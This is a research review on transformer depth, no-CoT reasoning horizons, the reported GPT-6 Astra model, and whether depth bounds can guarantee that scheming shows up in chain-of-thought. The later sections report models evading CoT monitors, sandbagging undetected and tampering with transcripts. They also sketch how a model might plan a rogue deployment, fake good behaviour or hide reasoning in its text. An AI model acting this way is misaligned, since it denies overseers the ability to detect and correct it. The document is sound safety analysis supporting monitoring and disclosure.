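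In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of depth use in existing language models. They gave the models short family stories, such as "Rosa has a son called Tom. Tom has a sister called Mia. Therefore, Mia is Rosa's", which the model should complete with "daughter". They varied the number of relations from 2 to 10. Since every answer is a single token, the model has to combine the relations without writing any intermediate steps.

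They tested models of up to 14 billion weights as released, then fine-tuned smaller ones on the stories in two ways. One method, LoRA, made small adjustments to the attention blocks only. The other changed all the weights.

| Training | Longer stories reach the answer in later layers | Layers used to combine information | Stories longer than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | In some larger models | Generally more for longer stories | Not applicable |
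| LoRA on attention | No | More for longer stories | Accuracy holds |
| All weights | Yes, most clearly in larger models | More for longer stories, and more overall | Accuracy falls |

Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens. Full fine-tuning produced the clearest adaptive use of depth, but the models lost their general language ability. These models may have failed on longer stories because they had already learned to use all their layers on shorter ones.

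The final answer can also understate what a model has worked out. On ten-relation stories, the logit lens recovered the correct answer from the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time, but the model's accuracy at the last layer was 10%. The later layers often replaced the answer with a blank line to fill in, perhaps because the prompt did not follow the format used in the model's training.

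### Why two lookups can take many layers

Two lookups can take many more than two layers, because the first result must be ready before the model reaches the layers that store the second fact. Suppose a model is completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and stores facts about marriages only in layers 8 to 14. If the name John Lennon reaches the final token at layer 16, the layers that could supply Yoko Ono have already run.

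The problem gets worse with longer chains. If a model stored each fact in one layer chosen at random, the chance that $k$ facts were in the right order would be about $1/k!$, which is one in six for three facts and one in 24 for four. Storing each fact at several depths can improve the odds, but it uses more weights. The problem affects facts in the prompt less because attention can fetch them in any layer, which may partly explain why models combine them more reliably than facts from memory.

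Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this order in six models. They took questions from a set of more than 82,000 and removed those that a model could answer without one part, such as the song title. To find out what a vector contained, they inserted it into another prompt that asked for a description, and checked which person or thing the model described.

Every column except the last covers questions that the models answered correctly. The intermediate name first appeared at the end of the song title, and the answer at the end of the question. Layer numbers are averages.

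| Model | Layers | Intermediate name appears | Answer appears | Failures fixed by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

In every model, the answer appeared by about the middle of the network. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half mostly refines a prediction. The comparison is approximate, because the layers that process the second prompt may do part of the computation.

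Back-patching tests whether the failures came from having too few remaining layers. Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and resumed the computation from there. The vector then passes through some of the layers a second time, much as it would in a looped transformer. Back-patching fixed between 32% and 66% of cases in which a model gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately but failed to combine them.

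These figures are generous, because a case counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some successes may be luck. Layer order also doesn't fully explain the failures, since Llama 3 8B still failed when Balesni and colleagues put its facts in layers in the right order.

### Training can put unused layers to work

Existing models may use little of their depth because of their architecture or because of how developers train them. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them used more layers for later steps of a calculation, unlike the large pretrained models. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions, and in MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers. But when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data, its use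 of depth hardly changed in most examples.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that training matters, because it compares models with the same final architecture. The researchers trained one model with 1.7 billion weights at full depth throughout. They started two others with fewer layers and repeatedly inserted copies of middle layers, four at a time, until these models were equally deep. They chose which layers to copy using a method called MIDAS for one model and LIDAS for the other.

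| Training | Prediction error | Mathematics word problems | Small reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth throughout | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| Grown with MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

On a task that required following variable assignments, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores but predicted text no better overall, so a developer who looked only at prediction error would not have noticed the change.

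Greater depth use and better reasoning do not always go together. Kapl and colleagues also tried LN-Scaling, which rescales each layer's input to make later layers more useful. In their tests it lowered the depth score, and the model scored 44.4% on the small reasoning tasks but only 11.0% on the word problems.

Developers can also change the connections between layers. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million weights, making the models narrower as layers were added. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the standard design's prediction error from 2.759 to 2.782. For Full AttnRes, which lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier ones, the error fell from 2.751 to 2.718 and kept falling up to 70 layers. Hyper-connections, which use several residual streams, showed the same pattern at this size but no clear gain from depth at 1.6 billion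 weights. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 use related designs, but the most similar designs tested did not improve consistently with depth.

A change in training like the one Kapl and colleagues made does not affect the depth bound. Suppose only the first 30 layers of the hypothetical 60-layer model, which account for about 2,670 of its 5,340 steps, build on one another's results. If better training made all 60 layers do so, the model could carry out chains of reasoning about twice as long, but its bound would still be 5,340 steps.

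Low measured use in one model therefore doesn't show that the next will also use little of its depth, even if the architecture stays the same. The largest model in these studies is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. The methods require access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot apply them to a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can judge whether it uses its depth better only from what it can do without a chain of thought.

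## Depth bounds compared with measured unwritten reasoning

If depth bounds are a good proxy for unwritten reasoning, models with higher bounds should solve harder problems without a written chain of thought. Checking this requires measuring what models can do without one.

### The no-CoT time horizon

A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues estimated it for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also called "Think Fast". They tested the models on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and safety-relevant skills such as reasoning about scheming. They used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in text before answering.

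The human times assume a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. Some come from existing records or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve equivalent to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's success rate on tasks that take people time $t$, $s$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the success rate is one half.

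GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167–691). A second measure uses the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each problem, instead of human times. By that measure, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. Horizons for software tasks with a CoT had doubled about every 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which has produced most gains since GPT-4.

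Depth bounds are upper limits on unwritten reasoning, while these horizons are closer to lower limits, because better prompts could reveal more ability. Some of the benchmarks also test factual recall, so a three-minute horizon doesn't mean the model can do three minutes' worth of reasoning.

### Comparing the growth rates

A doubling every 373 days is a yearly growth of

$$2^{365/373} \approx 1.97$$

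times, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.5. Opaque serial depth, by the earlier estimate, grows about 1.22 times a year. Even the slow end of the interval is faster than that.

The two rates are hard to compare, though. The horizon rate comes from tests of models, while the depth rate is a prediction from the growth of training compute. The units also differ, and nobody has shown that a task which takes people twice as long needs twice as many dependent steps. Some tasks are longer only because they contain more parts that a model can work on in parallel.

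*Think Fast* also provides a rough link between the two. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay by a member of the team, a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT horizon. If depth grows 1.22 times a year, the horizon would then double every

$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 1.22} \approx 1.3$$

years, or about 480 days. This is well inside the measured interval, so slow growth in depth is compatible with much faster growth in horizons.

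This doesn't show that depth causes the growth. The 1.3 figure comes from open models, and according to the essay, these experiments had several confounders and the number is imprecise. Size is an obvious confounder, because a model with 1.3 times the depth typically has about 2.7 times as many active weights, according to the fourth-root relation that Sheffield and colleagues found. A clean test would compare models that differ in depth but have the same size, training data and training compute. The available horizon data don't include such a comparison.

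### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the most important case so far because its no-CoT ability rose sharply while OpenAI said its depth was still close to that of an older model. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. About two days earlier, the technology news outlet The Information had reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, like Huginn, and that OpenAI was limiting looping to keep the CoT legible.

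OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded within hours that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's, which could mean anything from half to twice GPT-4's depth. Raschka points out that this also fits a model with more ordinary layers and no loops, although he considers looping highly likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *Think Fast*, noted that the statement is also consistent with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI has set low for now. If so, the company could raise the depth later with little or no retraining. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops for Astra, inferred from Pachocki's words.

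Pachocki also said that CoT monitoring was getting worse for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published three days after the release and quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he wrote that OpenAI's "ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI is similarly confident that architectural changes are not specifically responsible for one of the new problems, Astra's greater control over what it writes in its CoT. But the card does not explain how OpenAI ruled this out, and the claim does not cover how much Astra can do without a CoT.

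### Measuring Astra's horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics before its release. It measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had limited time for the tests and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), members of the *Think Fast* team later ran Astra on 37 of their benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests were too easy to show the limit of its ability. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the interval had no upper limit. The curve also implies that Astra would solve about 27% of tasks that take people 96 hours, which is hard to believe.

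To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2- to 96-hour tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that this assumption comes from neither the data nor the fitted curve. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, so it would probably fail very long ones. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, the median estimates ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. When they instead dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied, the estimate was 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out Astra's best results.

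They judge that the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This is 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's horizon, and far above their earlier forecast of about 7 minutes by 2028. Because the range depends partly on judgement, its agreement with AISI's result is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on imaginary tasks, and they show a large but uneven improvement.

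| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The researchers prompted Astra to act in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token. They used a different prompt for the other models, and Astra's may have drawn out more of its ability, though they doubt that this affects their conclusions.

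On benchmarks with usable curves of their own, Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds for KenKen, 24 minutes for competition mathematics and 2.6 hours for a task that involved spotting sabotage from another model's actions. A model with one fixed depth can therefore have horizons that differ several hundredfold between tasks, which a single horizon figure does not show.

Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. By the formula that Sanford and colleagues proved for a similar task, pointer doubling would need only five layers for a ten-lookup chain, so this result doesn't show that Astra took ten serial steps.

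### Chains of facts and calculations

Longer chains of facts are harder to shorten because a model has to retrieve each fact from its weights. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions, most of which involve such chains, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model.

In one group of questions, the model had to identify a capital city, identify the inventor its international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. The versions differed in how they described the city.

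| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model could skip much of the geography. But Astra's accuracy fell as the description of the city became longer, and it would not have fallen so much if Astra had relied only on this shortcut. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

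He made up many of the questions himself, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. But his test is small, and he chose these examples because he found them instructive. He estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of them in less than two minutes. A model with a 30-minute horizon on mathematics can therefore fail at a two-minute chain of facts, and the number of dependent steps may be a better guide to the difficulty of such chains than the time a person needs.

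LatentMathBench does not require stored facts. Each problem is a random program that updates a few variables line by line, and the model must give the final value of one of them. For example, if $a$ starts at 5 and $b$ at 3, the lines $a = a + b$, $b = a - b$ and $a = a + b$ set $a$ to 8, $b$ to 5 and $a$ to 13. Each line ends with a few words that prompt the model to work out the new value as it reads, but the model may write only the final answer.

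In the first version, Astra's horizon, measured in program length rather than human time, was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times GPT-4's. The developer then found that Astra could often predict the result of a long but simple program without carrying out every step. Division makes this easier because dividing a small number by a larger one and rounding down gives zero, whatever the small number's exact value.

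To block such tricks, the developer wrote two more versions. One only swaps the values of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and "exclusive or", which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

Crude guessing is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's lead, but this doesn't show that Astra carries out three times as many steps in sequence, because a model can combine swaps in pairs, as with the card shuffles described earlier. The second version seems harder to shorten, especially with only one variable, which the developer considers the best test of purely serial calculation. The results cover only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's service blocked the requests.

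### Shorter and more controllable reasoning

OpenAI also found that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks with reasoning switched off, including some that require an immediate numerical answer. Its CoT had become less useful to overseers. At most CoT lengths, a second model that read only the CoT was worse at judging what Astra had done than what GPT-5.6 Sol had done.

Most of this drop occurred because Astra wrote shorter CoTs that left out evidence, and sometimes wrote none. When its CoTs were longer, most of the difference disappeared. OpenAI attributes the change to both a lower tendency to reason in text and less need to do so, but only the reduced need is relevant to depth.

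Astra can also control its CoT far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave the models problems with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between upper and lower case. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI reports that this ability rose together with the ability to work without a CoT. This may be because a model that can solve a problem in its activations doesn't need the CoT to solve it, so it can write the CoT in any form.

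In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target on a computer network. When they also said that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, but did not ask it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

Astra still has to write down some of its reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on a programming task. The mathematics problems normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its text and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. Because OpenAI chose problems for which Astra needs a chain of thought, the test doesn't show how difficult a problem can become before Astra needs one.

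### Why Astra improved so much

More depth could explain a larger share of the improvement than "a factor of two" suggests. As mentioned earlier, Astra might be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. AISI's measurements put Astra's horizon at 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, this would take

$$1.3^{\log_2 8.6} \approx 2.3$$

times as many layers, which is within that range. But the 1.3 figure is uncertain and describes models whose layers all have their own weights. The essay that reports it expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

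Some layers also do routine work, which magnifies the effect of adding more. Suppose a 60-layer model needs 40 layers to read the question and prepare the answer, leaving 20 for a chain of calculations. A 120-layer model with the same routine work would have 80 left, so in this invented example, twice the depth could produce a fourfold lead on a strictly serial task. The effect is larger still if steps can be combined in pairs. At the rate Merrill and Sabharwal measured for card shuffles, a sequence seven times as long would take only about 14 more layers.

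The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving drew a similar conclusion from conversations with experts on circuit complexity, who think a depth bound rules out little unless it is very low.

Astra may also use its depth better. If a model finds one fact too late to look up the next, a loop lets it use earlier layers again. Subramani favours this explanation, and it fits the back-patching results of Biran and colleagues. It also fits *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study described by Raschka, which found that looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. If Astra has no loops, better training could have had a similar effect, as it did in the models of Kapl and colleagues.

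Parallel work probably accounts for part of the result on mathematics. In *Think Fast*, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, although this filler adds almost no serial depth. Filler helped much less on most other benchmarks. On one set of questions about scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 percentage points. The gain on mathematics shows only that Astra can use extra positions. Parallel work would explain Astra's lead over Sol only if Astra also did more of it than Sol on the same prompt.

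Memorisation could inflate AISI's result in particular, but it cannot explain success on random programs or on questions Subramani had just invented. Astra could still have learned better general shortcuts, such as the one reported in LatentMathBench. Such a shortcut is a real ability and would also help with hidden planning if it applied there.

Sharing a cache between loops is a poor explanation for these results. It normally lengthens the hidden chain only while the model generates tokens, but most of these tests put the whole problem in the prompt and required an immediate answer. Cache sharing could explain the scores only if OpenAI processes prompts unusually, such as token by token or in small pieces.

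Finally, OpenAI's "depth of the computation graph" may be a different quantity from opaque serial depth. Pachocki did not say whether it counts layers or elementary operations, or whether it covers one token or a whole answer. If it covers one token, and some unreadable state passes between tokens, Astra could be within a factor of two of GPT-4 and still have a far higher opaque serial depth over a long answer. There is no public evidence of such a state in Astra.

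A moderate increase in depth, together with better use of it, seems the most likely explanation on the current evidence, with parallel work adding to the results on mathematics. Subramani reports that OpenAI considers Astra simply more intelligent. He objects that this leaves out the mechanism, since something must let the model retrieve and combine more facts before it answers.

Further tests could separate the explanations, which have different consequences for depth as a proxy.

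| Explanation | Result that would support it | Consequence for depth as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| More depth | Similar models trained with fewer loops or layers lose most of the gain | Depth is informative, but even a factor of two matters |
| Better use of depth | An equally deep model with different training or no loops does much worse | Ability can rise a lot while the bound stays the same |
| More parallel work | The lead over Sol is largest on problems that split into independent parts | Depth has to be read together with width and prompt length |
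| Memorised answers or shortcuts | The lead shrinks on new problems that block known shortcuts | The horizon overstates new reasoning, so it is a weak test of the proxy |
| Cache sharing | Filler that Astra writes helps more than the same filler in the prompt | Depth per token does not bound a whole answer |
| Different definitions | A count under Redwood's rules gives a much higher ratio to GPT-4 | OpenAI's figure is not a measure of opaque serial depth |

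Outsiders could run the filler test now by asking Astra to write the numbers from 1 to 500 before it answers, then comparing its accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt already contains those numbers. An ordinary transformer, or a looped one with separate caches, does the same computation on a token whether it wrote or received it, as long as the rest of the text is identical. If Astra were much more accurate after writing the numbers itself, that would suggest that something other than the tokens passes from one step to the next.

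The tests that vary depth require OpenAI's cooperation, because only the company can change the number of loops or train a matching model without loops. Redwood Research wants outsiders to verify its proposed architectural disclosures. For Astra, the most useful details to disclose would be the number of loops, how the cache works, and a depth calculated under published rules.

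## From a depth bound to a conclusion about scheming

Even if OpenAI published Astra's exact depth, outsiders would need a further argument before they could conclude anything about scheming. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Working out a deceptive strategy in a given situation takes at least $s$ dependent steps.
2. The model cannot do these steps in parallel or retrieve their results from training.
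3. The model's opaque serial depth leaves room for fewer than $s$ steps.
4. Therefore, part of the reasoning must appear in text.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

### How much reasoning deception takes

Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most worrying things a model could do undetected seem to need a lot of serial reasoning. Their examples are starting a rogue deployment (running inside the company without its oversight), performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. Starting a rogue deployment might take several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. The model might have to find machines that nobody watches closely, work out which permissions it needs to use them, check whether getting those permissions would leave a trace, and change the plan if so.

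Other deceptive policies are much simpler. A model could reach "behave well for now" in about three inferences: the developers will change it if it misbehaves, a changed model would no longer pursue its goal, so it should behave well until they can't change it. Following this policy may take even less reasoning. On an ordinary request, the model satisfies its overseers by giving the same good answer an honest model would give. The deceptive model needs extra reasoning only to notice the rare situation in which it could safely act otherwise.

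Sheffield and colleagues concede that models can do some bad things without much opaque serial reasoning. They hope, but do not show, that many of the more dangerous actions are difficult without it. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, may be one of the easier kinds of deception. OpenAI reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag undetected.

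A simple policy may not be enough for a model to scheme successfully, though. To sandbag convincingly on many tests, the model has to make plausible mistakes and keep its scores consistent. It still needs a plan when it gets a chance to do serious harm. The premise is therefore more convincing when applied to carrying out a complicated attack than to deciding to deceive.

A model could also plan one action at a time, using the result of each to choose the next. Its commands and files would then hold the intermediate results, which overseers can read, although each might look harmless by itself. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends monitoring actions as well as reasoning, because a model has to reason more carefully to make harmful actions look innocent than to take obviously harmful ones that nobody checks. So $s$ depends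 on the quality of the oversight as well as on the harm, and better monitoring of actions makes a given depth bound more reassuring.

### Shortcuts and stored plans

Complexity theory provides the best support for the premise that a model cannot shorten the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the conjecture that planning under uncertainty has no shallow circuits, and infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. But a deceptive plan only has to be good enough to work, and the model could do parts of the planning in parallel, such as checking many files for signs of monitoring.

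The model may also have already learned a plan from its training data. These data contain many accounts of people deceiving one another, and some describe how an AI system might do it.

The best reply is that a stored plan doesn't cover the details of a particular company's monitoring, so the model still has to adapt the plan to them. Nobody knows how many dependent steps this adaptation takes.

### How many steps fit into 60 layers

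A model's depth and $s$ must be in the same unit to be compared. Nobody has measured $s$ for any deceptive strategy, and the published bounds are in gate steps, which don't convert into steps of reasoning.

Less technical accounts often count each layer as one reasoning step. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, describes a model of about 100 layers as limited to 100 processing steps before it must write something. Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025) similarly equates Huginn's 132 layers with a maximum of 132 hidden reasoning steps. If a step of reasoning takes more than one layer, the real limit is lower. In the models that Biran and colleagues tested on two-fact questions, the intermediate name and the final answer appeared about four to nine layers apart on average. This suggests that looking up a fact can take several layers, but it is little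 evidence about the steps in a deceptive plan.

The next table shows how much the assumed rate matters for the hypothetical 60-layer model. The rates are invented.

| Layers per dependent step | Gate steps per dependent step | Dependent steps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 178 | 30 |
| 5 | 445 | 12 |
| 20 | 1,780 | 3 |

Suppose a deceptive strategy takes 16 dependent steps. The model has enough layers to work it out without writing anything down if each step takes two layers, but not if each takes five or 20. The bound is 5,340 gate steps in all three cases.

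A single shortcut can also change the conclusion. If the model can combine eight of the steps in pairs, as in pointer doubling, those eight steps take three rounds and the total falls from 16 to 11. If it has instead stored the results of ten steps as a plan, it needs one step to retrieve the plan and six to adapt it, for a total of seven.

| How the model gets to the strategy | Dependent steps | Layers needed at 2 per step | At 5 per step | At 20 per step |
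|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 16 | 32 | 80 | 320 |
| Eight steps combined in three rounds | 11 | 22 | 55 | 220 |
| Ten steps replaced by one retrieval | 7 | 14 | 35 | 140 |

If each step takes five layers, the strategy needs more than 60 layers without a shortcut but fits within 60 with either of the two shortcuts. These figures count every round and retrieval as an ordinary step. They also assume that all 60 layers are free for planning, which overstates the available depth because the model needs some layers to process the prompt and prepare its output.

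### What has to appear in the text

If all three premises are true, some information about intermediate results must pass through the text, but possibly not much. In Arike's example of a 50-layer model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning, attention can carry a result from layer 10 at token 3 directly to layer 11 at token 500. Arike's claim that anything computed before the 450th token must be summarised in text to influence the answer is therefore too strong. The model needs text only to continue a chain of computation beyond 50 layers, and a short, innocent-looking phrase might carry enough information to do that.

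The model could also encode the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide a computation in its text undetectably, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually succeed. So far, though, in experiments they describe on tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, the models struggled to evade a monitor while still performing well. A model that has to solve a hard problem in its text has less freedom to disguise its reasoning.

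Even clearly written reasoning helps only if someone notices what it means. Korbak and colleagues warn that chain-of-thought monitoring, like every other known oversight method, misses some misbehaviour.

A low bound can at most rule out chains of opaque reasoning that are too long to fit between two readable points. It doesn't rule out short derivations, stored habits, or schemes that a model writes down but overseers miss.

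### Why a high bound is not evidence of scheming

A high bound means the architecture permits long hidden chains of reasoning, but the model may not use them. Some of the depth may come from operations that take little compute, such as DeepSeek's normalisation loops, and a model that reasons at length in its activations may be doing arithmetic. Scheming also requires a goal that conflicts with what the developers want, and the length of a circuit is not evidence about the model's goals.

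The distinction between ability and intent also applies to a model's control over its written reasoning. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI researchers caution that such control does not prove intentional deception. In some of their tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

A high bound removes one reason to be confident that a model would reveal scheming in its written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues expect that a deep model might still write out misaligned thoughts, but that it would lose this tendency more easily than a model that needs the text to think. Training can unintentionally weaken the tendency. For example, rewarding answers that look good can change the reasoning that precedes them, and developers who keep adjusting a model until their monitors stop finding problems may end up with one whose problems are harder to see. A misaligned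 model might also have a motive to keep such thoughts out of the text. Sheffield and colleagues compare this to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models were motivated to tamper with their own transcripts.

### Threshold, ratio or warning

How much these uncertainties matter depends on how the bound is used. The most ambitious use is as an absolute safety threshold. A company might declare that any model with an NLS depth below 6,000 is too shallow to scheme without writing its reasoning down. To defend that number, it would have to know $s$, the number of gate steps in a step of reasoning, and which shortcuts the model has learned. Nobody knows any of these, so such a threshold currently has no basis.

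Comparing the depth of two architectures requires less knowledge than estimating how many dependent steps either one allows. Doubling the 60-layer model's depth would double the number of dependent steps it has room for, from 30 to 60, from 12 to 24 or from 3 to 6, depending on the rate. A developer can therefore say, without knowing which rate is right, that one design allows twice as much hidden serial reasoning as the other, provided that both models use their layers equally well. Better training can break this assumption by making a model use more of its layers.

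Arike recommends that, among architectures with roughly equal capabilities, developers should prefer the one that can do least in a single forward pass, because it is less able to form deceptive plans out of sight. In the comments, nostalgebraist objected that capabilities don't stay equal. GPT-4 could presumably solve some problems in one forward pass for which GPT-3.5 needed a chain of thought, but people didn't use chains of thought less, because they gave GPT-4 harder problems that it had to reason through in text. Arike replied that several designs might still match in the capabilities developers care about, and that the one with the weakest forward passes would then be the safest choice, even if all of them wrote equally long chains of thought.

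Depth is most useful for identifying designs that remove the readable bottleneck altogether. If the 60-layer model reasoned in vectors for 1,000 forward passes, it would have room for 3,000 dependent steps even at 20 layers per step. A deceptive strategy would fit whether it takes 16 steps or 1,000. Sheffield and colleagues make a similar case for their measure despite its flaws. The loops in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the recurrent attention in Kimi-K3 distort its results by small factors compared with the effect of removing the bottleneck at every token.

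Looped models are less clear-cut. According to Fortune (2026), the recurrent depth reported for Astra keeps part of the chain of thought out of natural language. If each loop has its own cache, looping lengthens the hidden reasoning between tokens, but the tokens remain a bottleneck. How concerning this is depends on the ratio of hidden to written reasoning.

### What developers could disclose

Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly report the depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that a company uses only internally, because an architecture is easier to abandon at the prototype stage and outside researchers need to keep up with new designs.

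Each report would give the approximate depth of the models in wide use and of the deepest model that has more than trivial use. Third parties could verify the report without seeing the architecture. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees might be enough, together with a way for employees to tell the third party if something is wrong. Companies would also describe how their agents communicate, for example whether they share activations or parts of their caches.

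The main advantage of depth is that a company can calculate it before training. An online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means reasoning in vectors instead of words), shows why this matters. One participant proposed that companies use a model internally only if it fails to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Another replied that by the time anyone can run this test, the company has spent a great deal on the model and wants to use it. Staff would argue over whether the test was fair, and retraining with a different architecture would be extremely expensive. A commitment not to train certain architectures would take effect before that money was spent.

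The first participant thought it would be easier to persuade a company to drop a design after tests had shown that it was harmful. This is reasonable for moderate increases in depth, where the proxy is least certain. But for designs that remove the bottleneck, the depth calculation is informative before training, and waiting for test results has a bigger downside.

A drawback of knowing NLS depth in advance is that it stays the same even if training makes the chain of thought illegible. Sheffield and colleagues considered counting text as readable only if it stays legible, but this would give developers an incentive to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. They also suspect that reasoning will be easier to keep legible in models with low depth, because they depend more on the text.

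Readers of a depth report therefore also need evidence about the text itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for this purpose. Naturalness and faithfulness concern the quality of the reasoning text, while detection and uplift concern how well monitoring works. The paper also calls for third parties to have access to chains of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four indicators.

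### Other measures of hidden reasoning

Three alternatives would capture things that depth misses.

| Measure | What it adds | Available before training | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth weighted by computation | Discounts long chains of trivial operations | Yes | Nobody has settled on a weighting |
| Maximum computation of an opaque system | Captures agents that exchange activations | Yes, for a planned deployment | Hardly separates a CoT model from a deep recurrent one |
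| No-CoT tests | Capture shortcuts, stored methods and better use of depth | No | The result depends on how hard the testers try |

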